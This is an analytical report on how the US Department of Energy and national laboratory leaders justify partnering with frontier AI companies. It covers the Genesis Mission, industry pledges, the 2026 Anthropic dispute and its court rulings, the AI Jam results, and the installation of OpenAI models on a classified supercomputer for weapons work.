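# How the US Department of Energy and national laboratory leaders justify partnering with frontier AI companies

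## What have the Energy Department and its laboratories agreed with AI companies?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds 17 national laboratories and is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Since 2024 its officials and laboratory directors have worked with frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that these partnerships speed up scientific discovery, help with nuclear weapons work and keep the United States ahead of China.

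Defenders of the partnerships usually argue that AI is useful to the laboratories, that the laboratories need private companies to get it, and that the present partnerships are a good way to get it. These are separate claims. Someone might think that an AI model is a great help to a physicist at Los Alamos and still doubt that the physicist has to get it from OpenAI, or that DOE has agreed to good terms. So it makes sense to start with who made the agreements, what each side promised, and what happened in 2026 when the president ordered the government to stop dealing with one of the companies.

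### Who decides what

Chris Wright, the secretary of energy since early 2025, runs DOE and answers to the president, and Congress sets the department's budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is part of DOE, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, three of the 17 laboratories, work on nuclear weapons for the NNSA. Most of the others, such as Lawrence Berkeley, do mainly unclassified research in fields like physics, energy and materials.

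The government owns the laboratories but, with one exception, hires contractors to run them and employ their staff. Triad National Security, a company formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research non-profit Battelle, runs Los Alamos. The University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel are among the partners in the company that runs Livermore, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. In practice, a laboratory can make its own deal to license software from an AI company or do research with one, if it follows its contract and DOE's security rules. DOE or the White House can stop such a deal.

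Laboratory directors Thom Mason at Los Alamos and Kim Budil at Livermore trained as physicists, and they know better than almost any outsider what their staff can do with a new tool, including in secret work. But they also head institutions that depend on federal money, and each is president of a contractor with an interest in keeping its contract. When the White House makes AI its flagship science programme, a director has little to gain from airing doubts. The Department of Energy's press release *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) quotes praise from John Wagner, chair of the laboratory directors' council, who welcomed "tools to work at the speed of innovation". Wagner may well be right, but DOE could have counted on such a quotation whether or not the tools worked, so it is weak evidence that they do.

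The weapons laboratories' interest in computing long predates chatbots and comes from stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable through simulation and experiment. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and the plutonium, plastics and high explosives in its warheads change over decades. Physicists write computer codes that model a detonation, check them against records of old tests and new laboratory experiments, and then use them to judge whether a change in an ageing part matters. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories give the government their assessment of the stockpile. The simulations need enormous computers, so these laboratories already had some of the largest in the world when the AI companies approached them.

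### FASST, the public plan

DOE's first big AI plan of this period, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), had a much smaller role for companies. DOE announced it in May 2024, under President Biden, and published a roadmap that July. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the goal as building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" in collaboration with universities and industry.

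The plan had four pillars:

- **Data.** DOE would organise the data that its laboratories had gathered over decades so that people could train AI models on them. Companies would get access as well as government and university scientists.
- **Computing.** It would build new AI supercomputers that used less energy for the same work.
- **Models.** It would develop its own foundation models, meaning large models that users can adapt to many tasks, for science and security.
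- **Applications.** Scientists would use the models on problems such as batteries, the electric grid and fusion.

The resulting systems would have been public, built by laboratory scientists on government machines from government data, with help from companies. DOE officials in 2024 clearly thought AI was useful to the laboratories. They also thought the government needed its own AI capability, which is a different conclusion from the one behind licensing someone else's model.

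Congress never gave FASST its own budget. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill on July 10, 2024 that would have given it $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported. The bill also called for yearly reports to Congress on progress and spending, and for a programme to evaluate the security risks of AI. Manchin argued that using existing laboratories, "instead of starting from scratch", would protect taxpayers. Congress did not pass the bill. In the autumn of 2024, DOE was still asking companies and researchers for ideas about FASST. The Trump administration later replaced FASST with the Genesis Mission.

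Meanwhile, individual laboratories had started using the companies' products. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply models to Los Alamos, and in February scientists from several laboratories tried OpenAI and Anthropic models at the one-day AI Jam. Livermore went furthest. *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (Washington Technology, 2025) reported in July that Anthropic's model Claude would be available to the entire laboratory, for research in fields from climate science to nuclear deterrence. News of a joint tool for spotting dangerous nuclear questions, described in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025), followed a month later. Livermore was now a customer for a finished commercial model, a very different arrangement from the one FASST's planners had in mind.

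### What the Genesis Mission order requires

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025 with an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it he directs the secretary of energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform has to bring together:

- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
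- AI agents that can explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine steps;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- federal, proprietary and open datasets, with secure access;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can help to run.

Wright had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem. He put Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, in charge. DOE set a goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade.

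Much of Trump's order repeats FASST, with the same laboratories and data and a similar goal of building scientific models. The bigger change is in how it treats companies. It gave Wright 90 days to identify computing that industry partners could offer, and section 5 requires him to set up ways of working with outsiders that have advanced AI, data or computing. One option it lists is the cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a laboratory and a company share a project and agree in advance who gets the rights to the results.

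The order requires partnerships to protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit". DOE must vet outside collaborators before they can use government data, models or computers. They must also meet uniform cybersecurity standards and comply with the rules on classified information, privacy and exports. Wright must write policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions from the programme, including those from experiments that an AI system directed.

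These requirements are sensible, but they are mostly instructions to write rules later. Suppose a company's model, running on a Livermore supercomputer and using decades of federal data, discovers a valuable new alloy. The order does not settle whether the company gets a share. It also leaves open whether a company may use federal data to improve the models it sells to everyone else, which would depend on the "data-use and model-sharing agreements" that Wright has to draw up. The order provides no money and makes the work subject to what Congress appropriates. Trump did require a yearly report on, among other things, the scope and outcomes of the partnerships, with the first due by November 24, 2026.

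On December 18, 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with its first partners, 24 organisations that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, along with chipmakers and cloud providers. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do without committing either to spend money. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating". Some had active projects with the laboratories, and others had only answered a request for information. DOE also promised that anything the partners produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means that it would not depend on one supplier's technology. If DOE keeps that promise, it would partly address the worry about lock-in.

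### The consortium and the pledges

The Genesis Mission Consortium has given DOE's partners a common forum since February 2026. Companies and laboratories meet in its working groups and pool expertise. By July it included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic bodies. On July 22 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had committed more than $800 million. It gave no breakdown, but most of the types of support it listed are in kind (computing, credits, access to models, cloud services and expertise), and direct funding is listed last.

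A larger round followed on October 8, when the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The other six companies account for the remaining $400 million or so. Wilkinson does not say whether the total includes any of the $800 million from July, so adding the two figures could count some pledges twice.

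The companies have pledged $2.4 billion in total. The FASST bill happens to contain the same figure, but Manchin and Murkowski proposed that amount *every year*, in public money that DOE could have spent on its own machines and people. Nvidia is spreading its $1 billion, the largest share of the companies' pledges, over five years, according to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers can generally spend a company's credits only with that company. Firms also tend to value credits at the price they would charge a customer, which is usually more than the computing costs them to provide.

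That last point is weaker than it might be, because computing is scarce and a company that gives it to scientists may have to turn away a paying customer. But 凤凰网 noted that it is unclear how the companies will reserve the promised capacity for researchers when cloud providers cannot meet existing demand.

The government is still paying for most of the programme. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes an effort that had grown from DOE to more than 15 agencies. Companies also influence how some of the public money is used. Wilkinson reports that large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis grants had to include a private-sector partner, and that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories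 and non-profits in the first 278 team awards. If DOE makes a corporate partner a condition of the grant, the number of scientists who have one is weak evidence that the laboratories need companies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* counts more than 5,000 proposals in the programme's first year, but this is also weak evidence, because scientists apply for grants when funding is available.

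### The break with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had about as close a relationship with DOE as any AI company. Livermore had made Claude available to all its staff, the NNSA was working with the company on nuclear safeguards, and Anthropic had signed one of the December memorandums. Anthropic then had a dispute with a different department.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin described what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon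 would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as indispensable to it, a point Lin emphasized. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26.

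On the afternoon of February 27, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote on social media. Agencies that relied on the company's products, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase them out.

The order also covered DOE's laboratories, although the dispute had nothing to do with their civilian science. Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* that Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley and across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees. The NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. By March 6, DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump,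 Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the defendant agencies from enforcing Trump's directive or anything they had done in response to it. Judge Lin delayed its effect by seven days, to April 2. DOE hosts a copy of the injunction on its website, and Lin later listed the NNSA's stop-work orders among the defendant agencies' actions. The injunction restored the situation that existed before February 27, so agencies could use Claude again, but they could still choose another supplier for ordinary, lawful reasons.

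In an unrelated move on June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of cybersecurity concerns, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It restored them around July 1, but only US organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

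Lin gave her main ruling on August 27, the day Trump's six-month phase-out would have ended. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she made the ban on enforcement permanent, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On September 25, in a parallel case, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate procurement law. Lin's ruling remained in force, ABC News noted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judging by the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals decision concerned the Pentagon's own information systems and the contractors who work on them. So it does not bar DOE from using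 Claude for its own research, although a laboratory might have to avoid using Claude in work it does for the Pentagon.

The NNSA ordered some work to stop, but neither DOE nor Livermore appears to have announced whether the laboratory's staff lost access to Claude in March, whether they got it back after April 2, or how DOE's review of its contracts ended. These details matter because the episode was close to a natural experiment on whether the laboratories need a particular company's model. If Livermore's scientists switched to a rival's model with little disruption, Anthropic matters less to them than the partnership's defenders imply. If their work suffered, they depended on the company, and a dispute about autonomous weapons in another department was enough to interrupt their research.

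By October 8, relations had recovered enough that the White House counted Anthropic among the contributors to the Genesis Mission. Thirteen days earlier, the appeals court had upheld the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems.

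## Why do they say science needs the companies' models?

The scientific case for the partnerships takes only a few steps:

1. General-purpose AI models can now help scientists form hypotheses, write code and plan experiments.
2. Training the best of these models costs more than a laboratory or a university can pay, so private companies train them.
3. The laboratories have data, experts and instruments that the companies lack.
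4. Each side therefore has something the other needs, and they should work together.

None of this is obviously wrong, but "work together" could mean anything from buying a subscription to giving a company decades of federal data.

### The argument from cost

Jason Pruet made a careful version of the argument in March 2025, when he ran the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos. He had once thought of AI as just another valuable tool. But he told Dickman (2025), in *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, that large models had since shown "extraordinary capabilities" in areas such as hypothesis generation, mathematics and biological design, and that he now favoured government investment on a scale he would previously have opposed.

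Pruet also cited the cost. A typical university might have 50 or 100 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with several universities, has 2,500. Pruet said the companies were so far ahead, and investing so much, that partnering with them was "the only possible path".

Pruet used the same facts to argue for *public* investment. After the Second World War, physicists needed particle accelerators that no university could afford, so the government paid for them. Pruet traced this arrangement to Vannevar Bush, the wartime science administrator who argued that the government should keep the frontiers of knowledge open to everyone. Pruet wanted the government to do the same for AI by paying for the machines needed to study it. He warned that leaving these "giant engines" of science to private industry could result in "a very different country".

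Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, puts more weight on the companies' money. In *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, sent to DOE and laboratory staff just after the programme's launch, Gil (2025) wrote that DOE used to be impressed by supercomputers costing billions of dollars, while companies were now building AI supercomputers costing tens of billions. He added that they planned to invest more than $2 trillion in American computing and data centres over five years, and he called partnership "our only path to success". Gil ran IBM's research division before he joined the government, so he knows what industrial laboratories can do and may also find it natural to rely on them.

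Gil's figures show that DOE can't outspend the industry, but it doesn't necessarily have to, since most of that $2 trillion will serve businesses and consumers. Once a company has trained a model, letting a few thousand more scientists use it costs little compared with training it. This is a good reason to use the companies' models instead of duplicating them, but it supports buying access as much as it supports partnering.

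A famous example supports the claim about data. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning model for predicting protein shapes. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from IFP, a Washington think tank that broadly supports the programme, cites this history to show what public data can do. But the Protein Data Bank is open to anyone, so neither DeepMind nor its competitors needed a partnership agreement with DOE to use it.

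### The AI Jam

On February 28, 2025, DOE let scientists at nine laboratories try the companies' models on their own problems for a day. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports about 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts, or roughly 13 per person. *It's Time to Jam*, Plata and Yazak's account for Brookhaven, puts attendance at over 1,600.

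The scientists used OpenAI's o3-mini and o1 pro, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Several laboratories also had access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that week. Each participant brought a hard problem from their own field and recorded what they asked, how the models answered and what they thought of the answers, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host 'jam session' to test AI models*.

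The rules, which the organisers published as Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), covered what would happen to these records:

- People could work in teams of up to about three, and could bring other AI tools for comparison.
- They decided which of their records to share. Laboratory leaders then checked the combined collection for sensitive material.
- The companies could flag items for removal from sessions that used their own models.
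- The laboratories and the companies could both use the final collection for research, and to train and evaluate models.
- Nobody could link results to a particular model in an outside publication unless all the participating companies agreed.

These rules make sense for a joint exploration but are a poor fit for an evaluation. Other laboratories, universities and taxpayers would want to know which model did best, and any one company could stop them from finding out.

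Participants' verdicts on the models were mixed, but fairly consistently so. Russell Bent, a mathematician at Los Alamos, asked a model to summarise ways of modelling natural gas networks and then to write code for one. It found many of the published formulations and wrote code that he could use directly in his existing software. His colleague Kipton Barros liked using the models to learn about unfamiliar fields but still worried about their reliability. Both accounts come from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025).

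The model did less well on harder problems. Paul Baity at Brookhaven asked it for code to simulate quasiparticles, a task he had chosen because it was difficult but checkable. The model quickly produced some of the files, but it got a particle's spin wrong and failed to identify which other files needed to change. Baity spent essentially the rest of the day fixing errors. He eventually got a program that modelled the interactions, but concluded that for moderately complex tasks, prompting the model probably takes as much time as it saves. Chuntian Cao, also at Brookhaven, got sensible answers about established methods for simulating how water scatters X-rays, but the model could not solve the new part of her problem, which nobody else had solved either.

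Pruet was much more enthusiastic. Based on "the energy in the room", he said, it "seems clear" that these technologies could "change the slope of progress in the country".

The energy in the room is evidence that scientists were interested. The accounts by OpenAI and by the Brookhaven, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories contain no figures for the share of questions solved, error rates or time saved. To show that the models speed up science, the organisers would have had to give similar tasks to scientists with and without the models, and time both groups until somebody had checked the answers. Counting prompts can't replace this comparison, because the total presumably includes many from Baity's long afternoon of troubleshooting.

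The models of early 2025 were also far weaker than those the same companies offer now, so both the praise and the disappointments are out of date. Someone repeating Baity's test today would probably get much further.

The Jam is decent evidence that the companies want something from the laboratories. Anthropic called it a "rare opportunity to get feedback" on realistic scientific tasks. Thousands of hard questions with experts' comments on the answers would be expensive to commission. The companies got permission to train on them, and the published rules contain no mention of payment in return.

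### Doubling the productivity of science

DOE's official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Gil wants the national laboratories to do it in five years. Meeting these goals would take annual growth of about 7% for the country and 15% for the laboratories.

Gil's letter does not say what growth it would measure. In March 2026, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he described the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of research *spending* and listed some milestones: quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. DOE could clearly meet or miss these milestones, but meeting them would not show whether productivity had doubled.

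The choice of measure matters a lot. If DOE counts scientific papers per dollar, the figure could rise without any more discoveries, because AI makes papers easier to write. A budget cut could also raise it. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, DOE asks for $7.1 billion for the Office of Science, its main funder of basic research, 13% less than in 2026. If the office's scientists produced the same number of papers with that budget, papers per dollar would rise by 15% without any help from AI, which is a full year's progress towards the laboratories' target.

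Supporters also mention much larger numbers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the Jam that he hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil predicted a future in which research can go a hundred times faster. Some tasks have already sped up by more than that. But if calculations take up a quarter of a project and AI makes them 100 times faster, the whole project finishes only about 25% sooner, because researchers still have to get time on the instrument, grow the sample and work out why the result looks odd. AI has to speed up most of a laboratory's work to double its output.

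IFP urged DOE to narrow its 26 challenges to fewer priorities and to set outcomes that Congress could check. It cited the example of the nuclear energy challenge, which aims to cut operating costs by more than 50% and halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor.

### What the first projects have delivered

DOE chose 278 projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). So although many companies are taking part, few are in charge. In October DOE announced 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six more of the smaller ones. It counts 297 projects in the programme's first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*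 (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

It is too early to expect much from them. Stephenson (2026), in *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*, told physicists in June that the smaller awards provide $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work. Even a team that started the day DOE selected it would not finish until April 2027. Those teams have until December 17, 2026 to apply for the larger, three-year awards, so they will have had less than five months to show results when they apply.

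The Department of Energy's public showcase of Genesis work includes a system of AI agents, built by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that plans chemical separations, learns from the results and tries again. It has recovered rare earth elements from magnets and high-purity magnesium from produced water, a waste product of oil and gas drilling. The showcase also includes MALA, a program by Sandia and the research centre CASUS that predicts how electrons behave in materials. For 2,000 atoms, it runs more than 5,000 times faster than the standard method.

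MALA, however, won an industry award in 2023, two years before the Genesis Mission existed. DOE describes most of the newly funded projects by their targets, such as cutting quantum sensor calibration from hours to minutes. The finished work in the showcase mostly supports the claim that AI is useful to the laboratories, not that they need a frontier company to provide it. Sandia and CASUS, for example, trained MALA on physics calculations for one narrow purpose. URSA, a Los Alamos system whose agents plan research and write code, is a better example for the partnerships' defenders, because its agents presumably run on a general-purpose language model and a company may well supply the best one.

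In November, a year into the programme, Gil said it was "making good progress" but was "limited by funding" and was not yet having as much impact as he thought it should (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Data is the main thing the laboratories are supposed to bring to the partnerships, and he said that getting existing datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort".

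### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing that would support Genesis. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the request, though a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three other offices. The House committee in charge of DOE's budget supports the programme but wants more detail on its costs, according to the American Geophysical Union's newsletter (AGU, 2026).

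Without a large new budget, DOE has mostly used money it already had. Stephenson told physicists that the $293 million for the round of grants would come from "prior and current fiscal year funds". IFP likewise found that most Genesis funding came from DOE's regular budget, although a 2025 law separately provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the NNSA.

In March 2026 DOE announced that it would merge its nuclear physics and particle physics programmes. All the physicists whom *Science* magazine interviewed expected DOE to reduce their programmes' funding to help pay for Genesis, according to an extract posted on a discussion forum (eppur_se_muova, 2026, *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers*). One of them, Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago, said DOE was merging the programmes because it had lost too many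 staff to keep the old structure.

Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He had earlier argued that DOE was pursuing AI "not because we're AI lovers" but to do better science, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service, AIP. On this view, using AI to study particle collisions is still physics research.

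IFP notes that DOE drew most of its 26 challenges from projects already under way at the laboratories, so some of the money has probably paid for similar work under a new name. If so, Genesis has taken less from other research than its critics fear and added less than its supporters claim. But the critics are partly right, because some fields lack the data or instruments to benefit much from AI, and researchers in them lose out if DOE favours projects that use it.

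The 2027 budget request gives them reason to worry. It would cut the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion, reduce DOE's Earth and environmental modelling by 76%, and redirect the remaining activities towards AI and Genesis, AIP reports. These are only proposals, and the House bill would instead increase the Office of Science's budget by $125 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

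Gil also gave the shortage of money as a reason for partnership, telling Wilkinson, "That's why partnerships are important." So part of the laboratories' need for donated computing and model access comes from public spending decisions, which Congress and the White House could change.

### Could the laboratories get AI another way?

The labs could buy access to the companies' models. Livermore more or less did this when it made Claude available to its whole staff, and an ordinary licence would cover most of what scientists liked at the Jam, such as drafting code and summarising papers. A customer can compare suppliers, switch between them and insist that they don't train on its prompts. But it has to pay, whereas the companies have promised Genesis researchers free credits.

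Kim Budil, Livermore's director, wants a closer relationship with AI companies. In the Scientific American interview *Kim Budil*, she observed that powerful technologies have usually come out of government-funded research, and that large language models did not. She asked how laboratories could work with the companies "not as providers but as peers", so that the public benefits and someone understands the risks. This is a good argument when a laboratory needs something the companies don't ordinarily sell, such as early access to test a model for dangers or a version that runs on a classified network. It is less convincing for routine uses, such as helping a chemist with a Python script.

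A laboratory could also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Neither Pruet in his interview nor Gil in his letter discusses this option, which is a significant gap in an argument that partnership is the only path. An open-weight model remains usable even if its maker raises prices or has a dispute with the government, and a scientist can rerun an old analysis on the same version. But the laboratory has to provide the computers and staff to run it, and the best open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones. The laboratories could test how much that difference matters for research. Berkeley Lab said that future Jams would add models from other commercial AI laboratories, but did not mention a comparison with open-weight ones.

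FASST was meant to train public models, and Genesis keeps that aim. In his letter, Gil promises to use the laboratories' data to train AI systems for science and engineering, and Fermilab is developing its own models for particle physics. Cost is a strong argument against building a public rival to the companies' best general-purpose models. Two of the supercomputers planned for Genesis, Lux and Equinox, will have about 10,000 GPUs each, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calls "modest". But specialised models like MALA can be much smaller. IFP expects many of the Genesis challenges to need such models, because off-the-shelf chatbots won't be enough. It also advises DOE to check that each new model adds something industry hasn't already built, for example by being open for anyone to use.

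The laboratories could therefore combine approaches, renting general-purpose models from several companies, keeping an open-weight model as a backup and training their own models where they have unusual data. Pruet's "only possible path" claim is most persuasive for the most capable general-purpose models, and even there it supports using the companies' products more clearly than sharing data with them.

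Pruet compared AI to oil and food when explaining why countries want their own, saying "you can't have somebody else control your AI." He was talking about nations, but a laboratory that builds its daily work around one company's model has a similar problem. The order to stop using Anthropic's products showed that access can end for reasons unrelated to research. It could also end when the free credits run out and the company sets a new price. A laboratory that can't move its data and software to another model would then have to find the money or redo the work.

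## What do they say the partnerships do for nuclear weapons work and public safety?

To use AI on secret data, the weapons laboratories, unlike Berkeley or Brookhaven, need the model installed on a classified network, because warhead designers aren't allowed to paste that data into a chatbot on a company's servers. An ordinary subscription doesn't cover such an installation, so the case for a special agreement is stronger here than in open science, if weapons work benefits from such a model.

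### Ageing warheads and tight deadlines

Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told a House subcommittee on February 12, 2025 that the need to modernise the nuclear deterrent was "urgent", given the new weapons that Russia, China and North Korea had deployed (Budil, 2025, *Testimony before the Energy Subcommittee*). Livermore is responsible for the nuclear design of two warheads, the W80-4 and the W87-1, which the NNSA has to deliver on what she called "stressing timelines".

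Designers working on an old warhead often can't replace a part with an identical one, because nobody makes the material any more or the old process was dangerous to workers. Every substitute changes the weapon slightly, so they have to simulate the effect of the change. Budil told Congress that Livermore's newest supercomputer, El Capitan, had improved the modelling of weapon performance by a factor of 20, and that AI could speed up the work further by changing its order. For example, Livermore researchers had started with the performance they wanted from an explosive charge, then used AI-guided simulations to refine the design until it achieved that performance.

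Most of Budil's examples were of AI that Livermore's own researchers had built or adapted. She asked for stronger partnerships, "particularly with industry", but she named no frontier AI company, and "industry" could mean chipmakers, manufacturers or fusion companies. Her testimony is good evidence that a weapons laboratory finds AI useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the laboratory needs OpenAI.

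At the same hearing, Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the country had to maintain a modern deterrent without rebuilding the factories of the Cold War, and that AI could accelerate every step from simulation to manufacturing (Mason, 2025, *Testimony of Dr. Thomas Mason*). He named OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. He said the government gets leading models, and the companies get to train theirs on scientific data that he considers the best anywhere.

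Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the NNSA is compromising safety to make new pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, and that elite scientists say the problem the new pits are meant to fix doesn't exist. If they are right, some of the deadlines are self-imposed, and faster tools would help the NNSA meet a schedule it doesn't need. But better research on how plutonium ages would also help settle the dispute.

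Budil doesn't think the existing methods are failing. In an interview for Scripps News' *How AI is playing a major role in national security* (2025), she said that 30 years of stockpile stewardship had revealed no technical need to resume nuclear testing, and that improvements in scientific tools were making such a need less likely. So the case for using AI in weapons work is mostly that it would speed up the work.

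### OpenAI's model on Venado

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, then move Venado to a classified network that researchers at all three weapons laboratories could use. Nextgov's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) had reported the previous July that the laboratory was planning a similar move.

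Mason explained the unusual part at the February hearing. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025), OpenAI had agreed to let the laboratories run its "raw model weights" on Venado. Anyone who has a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it, so AI companies normally guard them closely and let customers send questions to the company's servers. With a copy on Venado, the laboratories' questions never have to leave the classified network, and OpenAI presumably can't switch the model off from outside. (This wouldn't have protected Livermore in the break with Anthropic, since there the order to stop came from the president.)

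An OpenAI representative brought the model weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort. Joshua Keating described the delivery in an April 2026 Vox article, in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Gary Grider, a computing manager at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand was overwhelming. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Grider said. Such dependence is a better sign of usefulness than enthusiasm at a one-day event, but critics of the partnerships worry about depending on one supplier's model.

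Los Alamos announced on August 28 that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 for national security research. Keating dates the move to the secure network to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says "earlier this year". The laboratory listed the uses as studying plutonium ageing, ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats, and "other pressing national security research areas". In the release by NNSA (2025), Teresa Robbins, then the agency's acting head, described its broader use of AI to analyse diagnostic data, optimise experiments and improve how facilities run.

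A language model can presumably help someone write simulation code, search decades of reports and choose the next experiment, but it can't measure how a piece of plutonium has changed over 40 years.

Mason justified the deal in January by saying that threats to the country were becoming more complex, and in August by saying that the partnership would help the United States keep its advantage in AI. He gave his most persuasive reason at the hearing, where he said that OpenAI had already spent a huge amount developing its models and that companies might have little financial incentive to do classified work on their own. Los Alamos could benefit from OpenAI's spending, but only through an agreement with the company.

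In the same answer, Mason said Los Alamos had been using an open-source model from Meta. A laboratory can copy such a model onto a classified network without negotiating for it or having it delivered in briefcases. The need for OpenAI therefore depends on how much better its model is at this work, and Mason didn't compare the two models.

### Reducing the risk of war or speeding up weapons design?

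OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) described the nuclear part of the agreement in gentle terms, saying that the laboratories' nuclear security programme was "focused on reducing the risk of nuclear war" and on securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. The company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety.

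Los Alamos National Laboratory's undated fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, proposes a national programme that would speed up "all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases". The laboratory also wants to use its experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research".

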